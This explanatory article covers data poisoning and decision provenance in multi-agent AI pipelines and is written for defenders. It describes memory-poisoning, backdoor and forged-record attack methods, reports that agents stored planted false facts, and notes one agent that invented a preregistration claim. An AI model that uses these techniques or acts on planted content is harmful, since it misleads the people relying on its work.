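# Data poisoning in multi-agent AI and how to verify where a decision came from

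## Agent pipelines, poisoned data and records of origin

Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated data where an AI system will learn from it or read it. When several AI agents share a task, one may read the false data and another may act on it some steps later. To find out why a payment went out, for example, someone has to work backwards through the messages the agents wrote to each other. That work depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards.

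### How agents pass work along

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, file access or payment, to carry out a task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a loop in which software prompts the model, takes from its output the function to call and its inputs, runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt. Whatever the tools return therefore becomes part of the model's input.

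In an agent pipeline, one agent's output is another agent's input. Often an orchestrator divides the task among sub-agents. A handoff is the text or data that one agent passes to the next, including summaries and stored memory notes.

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through four agents: a reader that searches files and mail, a summariser that writes the case note, a reviewer that approves it, and a payer that can send money. A thief mails the company a forged notice, in the name of a regular supplier, announcing a new bank account. The reader finds the notice, the summariser puts the new account number into the case note, the reviewer approves the note, and the payer sends the money to the thief. In security terms, the mailbox is a source, a point where outside data enters the pipeline, and the payment is a sink, an action with real effects that the data may influence.

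The company handles 2,000 payment cases a month, of which 4 rest on a forged notice. A reviewer that approved every case would be right 99.8% of the time but would let all four thefts through. Accuracy is therefore less useful for judging a check than its detection rate, which is the share of the 4 forged cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of the 1,996 clean cases it wrongly flags or blocks.

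By the time the case reaches the payer, the notice itself is usually no longer visible because of how developers build such systems. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary sub-agent starts without the parent agent's conversation and gets its task only from the parent's prompt. It may then go through dozens of files, but only its final message returns to the parent, which may summarise that message again in its own answer. Developers do this to keep the main conversation short and to let several sub-agents work at once. However, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) points out that no single agent holds the full context once the work is split.

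Some designs pass on more of the conversation. Anthropic also offers a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the conversation but still returns only its final message. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two patterns. A manager can call specialist agents as tools and keep control of the answer, or it can transfer control to a specialist. OpenAI uses the word "handoff" in the narrower sense of such a transfer. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent then receives the entire previous conversation unless the developer sets a filter. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls from the history. In the supplier case, that would remove the trace of the reader's mail search. Without the filter, the payer would at least have the notice in its input, but a plain conversation history would not mark it as unchecked.

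### Poisoned training data and poisoned reading matter

An attacker who poisons training data changes what a model learns. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a dataset consists of a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content before a developer downloads it. The poisoned data alters the model's parameters, so it can cause bad output wherever the model runs, for instance whenever a certain trigger word appears. In run-time poisoning, the attacker instead controls a document or web page that the model reads while it works, and the model itself doesn't change. The forged notice is an attack of this kind, so there may be nothing wrong with any of the company's four models.

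A record can identify a forged notice by its arrival date and its place in a mailbox. Poisoned training data has no such location within a run, so a trace of the payment would end at a model version, and the investigator would then have to search the developer's data. Most methods for tracing decisions through agents therefore concern data that agents read at run time.

Researchers have not agreed on how to name or classify these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for training data and classify the poisoning of a searchable knowledge base under indirect prompt injection. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to agents, classifies poisoned retrieval under system and privacy attacks, separate from both injected prompts and poisoned models. Wang and Mannby call planted documents "corpus poisoning" and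 distinguish them from injected instructions.

The last distinction, between injected instructions and false data, matters most for a defender. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads. It works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in an email can act as a command. The forged notice would be an injection if it told the agent to skip the approval step. If it only gives a new account number, it contains a false fact but no command, and an agent that uses the number is working normally.

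Filters that look for commands detect little in such a text. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of its coding agent, Claude Code, scan a sub-agent's final message before the parent agent reads it. The scan looks for imitated control tags, mentions of the permission settings and markers that would open a new turn in the conversation. It disarms or flags these but never removes or rewords the sub-agent's text. A sentence with a wrong account number matches none of these patterns, so it would pass through unchanged.

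Experimental evidence suggests that the quieter method also works better. Wang and Mannby planted forged records in stores of files and had agents answer questions from them. An explicit instruction addressed to automated readers failed everywhere they tried it, while several of the forgeries written as corrections or archivists' notes succeeded. They write that what succeeds "makes no demand. It looks like a record." Their questions were about invented stories and had two possible answers, so the experiment does not show how often such forgeries would succeed with supplier payments. Which forgery worked also varied by product.

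An agent can also carry false facts from one task into later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memory, describes fabricated information that fits the task and contains no instructions, so an agent with a vague rule about what to keep stores it as knowledge. The information may be general, such as a supposed company procedure, or it may concern what a particular user prefers or requires. The agent then starts a later task from the stored note, without the original document in view.

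*The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that one well-made piece of fabricated evidence can be enough to shift a model's beliefs noticeably, and that each further piece adds less. In the example, one false notice is enough for the company to lose a payment. With fabricated evidence in its input, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B changed 37.6% of its suggestions. Another language model, GPT-5, judged whether a suggestion had changed, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

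The list of agent risks from OWASP (2025), an industry body that publishes lists of common security risks, has separate entries for memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. The theft using the forged notice succeeds because the channels between the four agents work normally and each agent passes on what it received, so the attacker doesn't need to break into those channels.

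### Provenance and decision provenance

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) introduced the term "decision provenance" for records that expose a "decision pipeline", meaning the inputs that led to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its effects. The paper predates today's language-model agents. It addresses systems made up of sensors, predictive models, databases and devices, often controlled by different organisations, and deals with legal accountability as much as engineering. People usually lose track of data when it crosses from one program or organisation to another. A reading from a faulty sensor can cause a string of failures far away and much later, and nobody may connect them to the sensor.

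Singh and colleagues proposed recording who data comes from and goes to, how each component processed it, and the surrounding circumstances, such as system settings and the actions of staff. They compared this to tracking goods through a supply chain. Investigators could use the record afterwards, and a system could use it while running, for example to refuse inputs that had passed through an unreliable party. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) later restated the idea for connected devices and added business processes and the state of a workflow to what a record might hold. Singh and colleagues did not expect provenance to solve every problem of accountability. Agent pipelines add another difficulty because a summariser rewrites its sources in new words, so a text search for the original may find nothing, whereas a sensor reading often passes between systems as the same number.

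A common vocabulary for such records has existed since 2013, when the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, adopted the PROV data model. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the model using three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. "Agent" has a wider meaning here than in AI, since a PROV agent may be a person, an organisation or software. Named relations connect the three types, and the main ones apply to the supplier case as follows.

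| PROV relation | What it links | In the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Used | An activity to an entity it drew on | Writing the case note used the notice |
| WasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that produced it | The case note came out of that writing |
| WasDerivedFrom | An entity to an earlier entity that shaped it | The account number in the note comes from the notice |
| WasAssociatedWith | An activity to a responsible agent | The summariser carried out the writing |
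| WasAttributedTo | An entity to an agent | The notice bears the supplier's name, falsely |
| ActedOnBehalfOf | One agent to another | The summariser works for the company |

A provenance chain links records of this sort from a decision back through each agent to the original sources. The chain can look complete and still be wrong, because PROV only defines the form of claims about origin. The record that attributes the notice to the supplier is well-formed but false.

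Derivation is harder to record than use. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it. The act of painting used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Likewise, when the reader opens twelve files and the summariser writes one paragraph, a log can establish that all twelve files were in the input but not, by itself, which of them shaped the paragraph.

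*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, defines a trace as what an agent run leaves behind, such as search queries, tool outputs and messages. Provenance adds the relations between these items. The survey also distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it, since a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. An auditor who found the forged notice in the chain could explain why the payment was made, but could not justify it.

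### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a digest of 256 bits. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one digit in an account number gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second document with the same digest as the first. To test whether a file *m′* is still the original file *m*, a program computes H(*m′*) and compares it with the stored value H(*m*). If the two differ, the file has changed. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this test for training data from the web, where the provider publishes the hashes and whoever downloads the data recomputes them. The test fails to detect a change if an intruder replaces both the file and its stored digest. Hash chains, in which each record contains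 a digest of the previous one, make such a replacement harder to hide.

A digital signature links a digest to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret, while anyone may have the matching public key. Signing computes *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)), and anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which returns yes or no. A yes means that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. The key could have been stolen, and the signature identifies the summariser only if the company knows which public key belongs to the summariser. Suppose software signs every case note on the summariser's behalf. A dishonest employee who later changes the account number in a stored note cannot make a valid signature for the new version without the private key. But if the summariser copied a false account number from the forged notice, the signature on its note is still valid.

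Such protection is still uncommon. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing and provenance and found that few reported traces that would reveal tampering. Ferrag and colleagues list cryptographic provenance tracking among the areas that still need research.

### Altered, true, permitted

A false note can have a valid signature, so an investigator has to check separately whether anyone altered the record, whether its content is true, and whether the rules permitted the action.

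Hashes and signatures bear on alteration alone. They compare a record with its own earlier state and contain no information about bank accounts.

To find out whether the content is true, someone has to compare the claim with a source the forger does not control. For example, an employee might call the supplier on a telephone number the company had on file before the notice came. The claim's verification status records whether anyone has checked it, who did so and against what source. "Unchecked" is also a status, and it should stay attached to the account number. One way to keep such a warning with the data is a taint label, a machine-readable mark on data from an untrusted source.

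A policy check is a rule outside the language model that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. For example, the company might forbid any payment to a changed account until a person has confirmed the change. Ordinary software applies the rule, so persuasive text cannot override it, but the check can still give the wrong result if the case note misstates whether the change was confirmed.

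Whether a record is unaltered, whether its content is true and whether the payment follows the rules are separate questions. If a clerk corrects a mistyped account number in a stored note, the record has been altered but is now true. If the payer sends the right sum to the right account before the reviewer has approved it, the record is intact and true, but the payment breaks the rules. In the case of the forged notice, nobody has altered the mail since it arrived, and the payment complies with a rule that requires only the reviewer's approval. Of these checks, only the telephone call to the supplier would stop the payment.

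## Finding where bad data can enter and checking it on arrival

A company can't phone a supplier about every document its agents read, so it first has to find where outside data enters its pipeline, then pick out the items that need a closer look before an agent uses them. In the supplier example the obvious entry point is the mailbox, but most pipelines have several others.

### Six entry points

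| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, mail and files | The ability to publish a page or send a message | Usually one session, and again whenever an agent rereads the item |
| Open datasets | An account on a hosting site | As long as the dataset stays online, and longer in anything people publish from it |
| Tool results | Control of the service behind a tool, or of content the tool returns | Usually one session |
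| Persistent memory | A document the agent will read, or a user account where users share one memory | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Other agents' messages | Influence over something an earlier agent reads | The rest of the run, or longer if an agent stores the message |
| Training data | Pages that a developer will collect, or a part in preparing the data | The life of the model, though later clean training may weaken it |

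Most of these routes require no access to the agent itself. The attacker in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* can't read the agent's memory, doesn't know which model it runs on, and works only through material the agent encounters in normal use.

The effect of a bad page or email usually ends with the conversation, but the email stays in the mailbox, so the next agent to search for the supplier may find the forged notice again. A planted memory can also affect later conversations. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, on how an assistant may act on such a memory weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

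An attacker can corrupt a message between agents by deceiving an earlier agent, as in the supplier theft. A sub-agent may also accept a forged record and report it as a finding. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler says that an agent that reads another's memory also picks up any errors or planted text in it.

Checks therefore work best at the point where data first arrives, while the company still has the sender's address and the original wording.

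### Training data and the 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) claim in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents can poison a language model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

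Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

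The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They taught it to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These results cover a narrow range of behaviour. Gibberish is easy to produce and notice, and the study didn't test whether poisoning could make an agent pay the wrong account. In a separate test, a trigger switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their evidence supports measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned documents instead of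 their percentage of the training data, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents would compromise a finished product.

The supplier company can't inspect its model developer's training data, so at this entry point it can do little more than choose the developer carefully and record which model version each agent used.

### How false notes get into memory

An agent's persistent memory is a store of notes that it keeps between sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes four channels through which agents write to it:

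- Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as told.
- The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model decides what that covers.
- The agent condenses a long or finished conversation into a summary and keeps the summary. Developers call this compaction.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure, or skill.

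The study lists nine weaknesses that leave these channels open. Two are in the model, which doesn't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, where developers write vague rules about what to save and ask for summaries without distinguishing trusted from untrusted text. The other five are in the surrounding software. It doesn't check notes before the agent stores them, and it puts text from every source in one context. An attacker can make a document long enough to trigger compaction while the false claim is still in that context. The software doesn't inspect new skills either, and an agent that refines its own skills treats every step that ran without an error as sound, so later versions keep the planted step and build on it.

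The study derives six classes of attack from these weaknesses and tests them with a benchmark called MPBench. The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones across seven kinds of work, such as email, web browsing and running code. In each attack case, the agent carries out a task that involves a planted text. A language model judge then checks whether the false content is in the agent's memory. If it is, the agent gets a related request in a new session, and the judge looks for signs that the false content affected the answer. The table gives the results for two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. The percentages for later influence count only the cases in which the agent had stored the false content.

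| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: storage / later influence | HERMES: storage / later influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An open request to remember something | 18.25% / 44.23% | 42.67% / 86.33% |
| Conditional command insertion | A request that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | 67.89% / 13.79% | 76.00% / 92.76% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | A claim repeated until it seems important enough for the summary | 45.10% / 11.31% | 85.17% / 69.86% |
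| Policy-conformant fact injection | A plausible fact with no instruction | 8.33% / 5.93% | 64.50% / 42.12% |
| False precedent insertion | A record of an invented past success | 31.67% / 11.72% | 73.33% / 35.45% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task that the agent will turn into a skill | Not applicable | 58.33% / 61.67% |

The forged notice is closest to the plausible fact. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that both enter memory and influence a later session, about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how their developers built the memory. HERMES saves more freely and puts its stored notes into the prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw retrieves its notes only when it calls a search tool.

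The results also come from a single model, and another might store more or less of what it reads. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the planted text in a block labelled as external data, whereas a deployed agent would fetch it with a tool. The difference between the two designs is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

The study also tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on the planted texts. The best of them, PromptArmor, flagged 67.67% of the attacks and 1.00% of the harmless texts. It caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands, but 42.50% of those that read like ordinary content. Retraining or adapting three of the detectors for memory poisoning didn't solve the problem. This kind of intake filter is worth having against crude attacks, but the company couldn't rely on it to stop a well-written notice.

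### Attacks by fellow users and by documents

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory bank. The attacker tries to make the agent confuse one person's records with another's. In a medical example, the agent would look up the wrong patient's prescription.

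Without editing the agent's memory, the attacker uses carefully worded questions to make the agent write a false link between two patients into its own reasoning. The agent then stores the question and the reasoning as an example. When a victim asks a similar question, the agent retrieves the example and follows it. Averaged over three agents that handled shopping, medical records and general questions, the attack got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the intended false reasoning 76.8% of the time.

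The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The attack also depends on shared memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common, and that an attacker could hijack an account where memory isn't shared. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* leaves shared memory out of its tests because sharing puts the attacker in a stronger position. The agent writes the false entry, so a log that names only each entry's author would point to the agent. The log also has to record whose question led to the entry.

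Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attacker who has no account and controls only a document that the user gives to an assistant. They call the method "sleeper memory poisoning" because the false memory may do nothing until a later conversation. For the attack to work, the assistant must store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it.

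The researchers measured these steps separately on six recent models. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored false notes about the user's preferences or beliefs in 64.2% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 99.8%. False notes meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it sends files, were harder to plant, with rates from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false notes when the researchers changed the software around it to present documents and memory tools in the style of other providers.

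Retrieval depended mainly on the subject of the later conversation. When a separate model selected the memories, it retrieved the false note in at least 90% of related conversations and at most 18% of unrelated ones. Once a note about actions was in the context of a related request, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests. The paper's abstract gives these two figures, which are easy to misread as the success rate of the whole attack. With all three steps combined, the success rate for related requests was between 3.0% and 66.0% for actions and between 41.0% and 73.9% for conversational behaviour. For unrelated requests, it never exceeded 5%. A test that stops after the first session would miss the delayed effect.

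Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false note in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these counts confirm that the method works on real products but don't estimate how often it would succeed.

Marking documents as untrusted on arrival helped some models much more than others. The researchers put tags around outside content and told the model not to form memories from it. For notes on preferences and beliefs, this cut GPT-5.5's storage rate from 99.8% to 4.6%, but GPT-5.4 still stored 69.6%. A set of automatically optimised instructions held Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. A company would have to test such a measure on its own model, and again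 after changing models.

### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) searched links in email traffic over 60 days for attempts to influence the memory of AI assistants. It found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in fields including finance, health and legal services. Most sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" on the companies' websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software lets any website owner build such buttons.

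In this method the request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. A filter that examines only incoming documents would miss it, so Microsoft suggests searching mail and chat for links that point to AI assistants and contain words like "remember" or "trusted source". That search would miss a planted fact that uses none of those words.

Cisco's MemoryTrap shows what a more hostile attacker might do. According to Help Net Security, Cisco's researchers found a way to compromise Claude Code's memory. Habler explains that one poisoned memory entry could spread to other sessions, users and sub-agents because they share context. The researchers disclosed the method, and it no longer works. The interview gives no success rates and describes a demonstration by researchers rather than an attack on a customer.

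Microsoft calls memory poisoning for promotion widespread, but its figures are for attempts, and it could no longer reproduce the effect in several previously reported cases. It also says that every case came from a real business, not hackers or scammers. Together with MemoryTrap, this fits the view that criminals do not yet use the method widely. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because a victim may never connect a bad decision with a note that an assistant saved weeks before. Judging by the marketing cases, anyone who wants to try the method can probably do so with little effort.

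### An experiment with poisoned open datasets

An attacker can also reach research agents through open datasets, because the agents search for data themselves. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested what happens when someone copies a genuine dataset, alters it and uploads the altered copy. They say nobody has yet observed this in practice.

They chose five topics: immigration and fertility in Europe, discrimination in hiring, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each topic they made two false versions of a real dataset, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it. The real hiring data, for example, ended in 2021, so they added rows from invented studies of later years. Every false version also came with a misleading description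 file, but none contained hidden instructions to the agent.

The researchers put the datasets on four well-known hosting sites: GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. They used private storage to keep the false data off the public internet, and gave the agents a search tool that made it look public. One author prepared the poisoned data, and another wrote the research prompts without seeing it. The prompts named a research question but no dataset.

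The three agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing them with three wordings of the prompt, two false versions per topic and five repetitions took 450 runs. The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.56% of runs, meaning false results reached the agent's report without any caveat. In a further 9.78%, false results appeared alongside a caveat or a partial detection.

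The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of 450 runs (6.0%). In 23 of those, the agent attributed it to poor methods or reporting, and in the other four it recognised deliberate manipulation.

Codex was the most resistant agent. The attack fully succeeded in 31.3% of its runs, compared with 55.3% for Claude Code and 62.0% for Gemini CLI. The two directions of falsification worked about equally well. A longer prompt that asked for critical analysis reduced the share of reports with a false conclusion from 61.33% to 26.67%, but it didn't reliably improve detection. Most of the reduction came from agents that never downloaded the dataset or judged it unsuitable for the more demanding question.

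Some agents also made the poisoned dataset look better than it was. One wrote that the researchers behind it had preregistered their study, though this wasn't in the description file. Others repeated the file's criticism of the genuine dataset, so finding both datasets didn't always help.

### What a provenance audit adds

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah then ran another 450 trials with new conditions, 150 runs each. The baseline used the shortest prompt. A "scientist persona" added a description of an honest, critical and statistically careful researcher to the agent's standing instructions. The last condition combined this persona with a provenance audit, in which the agent had to carry out five checks on each dataset and combine them into a risk rating:

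- Look for credible publications that use the dataset.
- Look at signs of reputation, such as stars, downloads and citations.
- Calculate simple statistics, such as the range and mean, and look for impossible or suspicious values.
- Retrieve other datasets on the same subject and compare their scale, distribution and structure.
- Consider whether someone may have manipulated the data on purpose.

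| Share of runs | Baseline | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Agent flagged it, fully or partly | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |
| Full or partial success of the attack | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |

With the persona alone, the attack still fully succeeded in 16.67% of runs. With the audit, it never fully succeeded, even though the agents failed to flag the data in more than a fifth of runs and used it in 40%. This is possible because an attack counts as a full success only if false statistics or conclusions reach the report and the agent raises neither an alarm nor a caveat. An agent that never finds the dataset, or drops it as unsuitable, prevents a full success without detecting anything.

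By the same definitions, 13 of the 60 audited runs in which the agent used the data were partial successes, because false results got into the report with a warning of some kind. In the other 47, the agent either identified the poisoning in full or produced a report without the false results. Zero full successes in 150 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, by the method that Gyevnár and colleagues use for their other confidence intervals.

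The researchers modelled how the scores from the five checks predicted a high-risk rating. They report odds ratios, which measure how much the odds of that rating multiply as a check's score rises. Inconsistency with other datasets had the largest odds ratio, at about 648, followed by statistical anomalies at about 145, missing publications at about 33 and weak reputation at about 30. The explicit question about manipulation was not among the most important predictors, though it may have made the agents more alert in general.

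These numbers describe how the agents arrived at their own ratings, not how well each check separates false data from genuine data. The researchers also didn't test the audit with single checks removed. Still, the order makes sense for a defender. An attacker can inflate download counts, and every hosting site in the study except GitHub counts the owner's own downloads. Making a forgery agree with independent datasets is harder, because the attacker doesn't control those datasets and wants the forgery to show a different result.

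The audit led agents to advise against a genuine dataset in three cases, a false-positive rate of 2.0%. All three datasets contained real statistical oddities, and the agents gave these too much weight when they combined the checks. At the same rate, the supplier company would hold up about 40 of its 1,996 clean payment cases a month to look for 4 forgeries.

Detection under the audit rose by a further 18.67 percentage points when the researchers counted a dataset as flagged if at least one of the three agents flagged it. Clean data would then also have three chances of being rejected, so a company would have to measure how often clean data is rejected too.

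The result applies to tables of social data and to an attacker who had not prepared for the audit. Gyevnár and colleagues expect more advanced attackers to combine several methods and defenders to need further measures. Someone who knew the five checks could, for instance, upload a few matching datasets for the agent to find, so the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the other sources are independent.

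### Checking the forged notice on arrival

The company can adapt these checks to the forged bank notice. A short program runs them when the mail arrives, before the reader passes anything to the summariser.

The program first compares the sender's address with the address on file. A mismatch is a good reason to stop, but a match is only weak evidence that the message is genuine, because the thief may have broken into the supplier's real mailbox. The logo and polite wording are like stars and downloads, because a forger can fake them. Next, the program tests whether the account number has a valid format. This catches typing errors but not fraud, because a thief will give a working account.

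Comparing the notice with other records is more useful. The program finds a different account number for the supplier in the company's own payment file, and no mention of a change in the contract or recent invoices. But a genuine notice would produce the same result, because the old records can't contain the new number. The intake check can show that the notice would redirect money, but not whether the supplier sent it.

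So the program should hold every such notice, even if nothing looks suspicious. Suppose that 36 suppliers really do change their accounts in the same month as the 4 forged notices. The program would hold all 40 notices, giving a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 36 out of 1,996, or about 1.8%. An employee would then make 40 telephone calls, using the numbers already on file, to find out which changes are genuine.

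Until the call, the program records the notice as an unchecked claim from outside mail and keeps the old account number active. It should also keep the new number out of the agents' persistent memory, because an agent handling a later case might retrieve the number without the notice. A supplier the company has never paid needs a different procedure, since there is no earlier account to compare and the only telephone number may be the one in the mail.

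## Estimating how far a false record spreads

Some forged notices will get past the check on arrival. The new account number might be in the small print of an ordinary invoice, where the program doesn't recognise it as a change of account. The chance that the company then loses money depends on how often the reader accepts such a notice, how often later agents pass the number on, and how often the checks before payment miss it. Researchers have measured each of these rates, mostly using invented facts or altered numbers, and multiplying them gives a rough estimate of the risk.

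### Strong agents with weaker readers

Developers can save money by letting an expensive model direct the work while a cheaper one reads the files. In their experiment with forged records, which covered 180 invented facts, Wang and Mannby tested how this division affects the risk. Because the facts are invented, a model can't have learned the answers in training. One story names the designer of a "compact" and mentions a road surveyor with the same first name. The question asks who designed the compact.

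The genuine record of each fact stayed in a store of files alongside forged documents that supported the wrong answer. Most forgeries could be recognized because they predated the record they claimed to correct and lacked the accession line, a catalogue entry found in every genuine record. A wrong answer counted as harm only if the model had answered correctly without the forgery.

In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator, which directed the work, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 read the files. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6-sol was the orchestrator and GPT-5.6-terra read the files. The researchers removed the orchestrator's file tools in Claude Code so that it had to delegate, but in Codex they could only instruct it to delegate. They also wrote a small program, the reference harness, to repeat the test with software they controlled.

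The forgeries took several forms. A "correction" is a notice that someone has amended the earlier record. A "gloss" is a note in which a senior archivist claims that the record was misread. "Volume" is several later documents that repeat the false version, and "stacked" combines all of these in five documents among 35 files. A "clean correction" is a correction without the giveaways. The table gives the number of harmful answers, with a dash where the researchers didn't run the test.

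| Product and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Weaker model reads alone | Strong model delegates to weaker | Strong model delegates to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31/180 | – | 128/180 | – |
| Claude Code, clean correction | 175/180 | – | 173/180 | – |
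| Codex, gloss | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Codex, volume | 0/180 | – | 0/180 | – |
| Codex, stacked | 99/180 | – | 122/180 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex, clean correction | 180/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Reference harness, volume | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |
| Reference harness, stacked | 27/180 | – | 149/180 | – |

With the stacked forgery, Opus 5 made one error when it read the files itself and 75 when Haiku read them. With the gloss, GPT-5.6-sol went from no errors to 44 when it delegated the reading. The errors almost disappeared when the sub-agent ran the same strong model, and there were none when the store held no forgery, so delegation alone doesn't explain the increase. In the reference harness, five pairs with a weak sub-agent each made between 92 and 148 errors out of 180, while three evenly matched pairs made between 1 and 6.

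Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. The results for the gloss fit this well, since the delegating systems did about as badly as their weaker readers. The results for the stacked forgery fit it less well, because Haiku alone made 136 errors and Opus 5 evidently rejected many of its false reports. The arrangements also differed in the task given to the reader. A model reading alone chose between two named answers, while a sub-agent summarised what the files contained because the orchestrator wrote its instructions. The researchers could give both the same wording only in their own harness.

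According to the paper's abstract, strong models reading alone made almost no errors in over 1,000 trials, but that count (2 in 1,080) includes only the forgeries these models resisted. GPT-5.6-sol accepted 172 of 180 plain corrections. With the giveaways removed, Opus 5 accepted 175 of 180 and GPT-5.6-sol accepted all 180, so delegation could hardly make things worse. A stronger model therefore protects the company against forgeries that contain a mistake, but probably not against a notice whose dates and references all agree.

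How well a model resists a false claim also depends on how the claim arrives. In a simulated comparison of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to a forged document every time but never to another agent's bare assertion. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in to the forged document 9% of the time and to the bare assertion 43% of the time. Across the 18 models, those that resisted one kind of claim tended to give in to the other. The company should therefore test its reader on forged notices rather than rely on a general ranking of models.

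### What the sub-agent's summary leaves out

Claude Code keeps the sub-agent's report, so the researchers could compare it with what Opus 5 noticed on its own. With the stacked forgery, Opus 5 noted the forged record's missing origin in all 180 direct readings, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 summaries mentioned it. A summary can also drop a mark such as "unchecked".

Opus 5 accepted the false answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the summary kept the warning (22%) and in 54 of the other 84 (64%). Losing the warning seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 made only one error in 180 cases when it read the record itself. The evidence from the gloss is weaker. Errors occurred in 4 of the 55 cases where the summary kept the warning (7%) and in 16 of the other 125 (13%), a difference that could be due to chance. Whether a summary kept the warning was also not randomized,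 so the summaries that kept it may differ in other ways.

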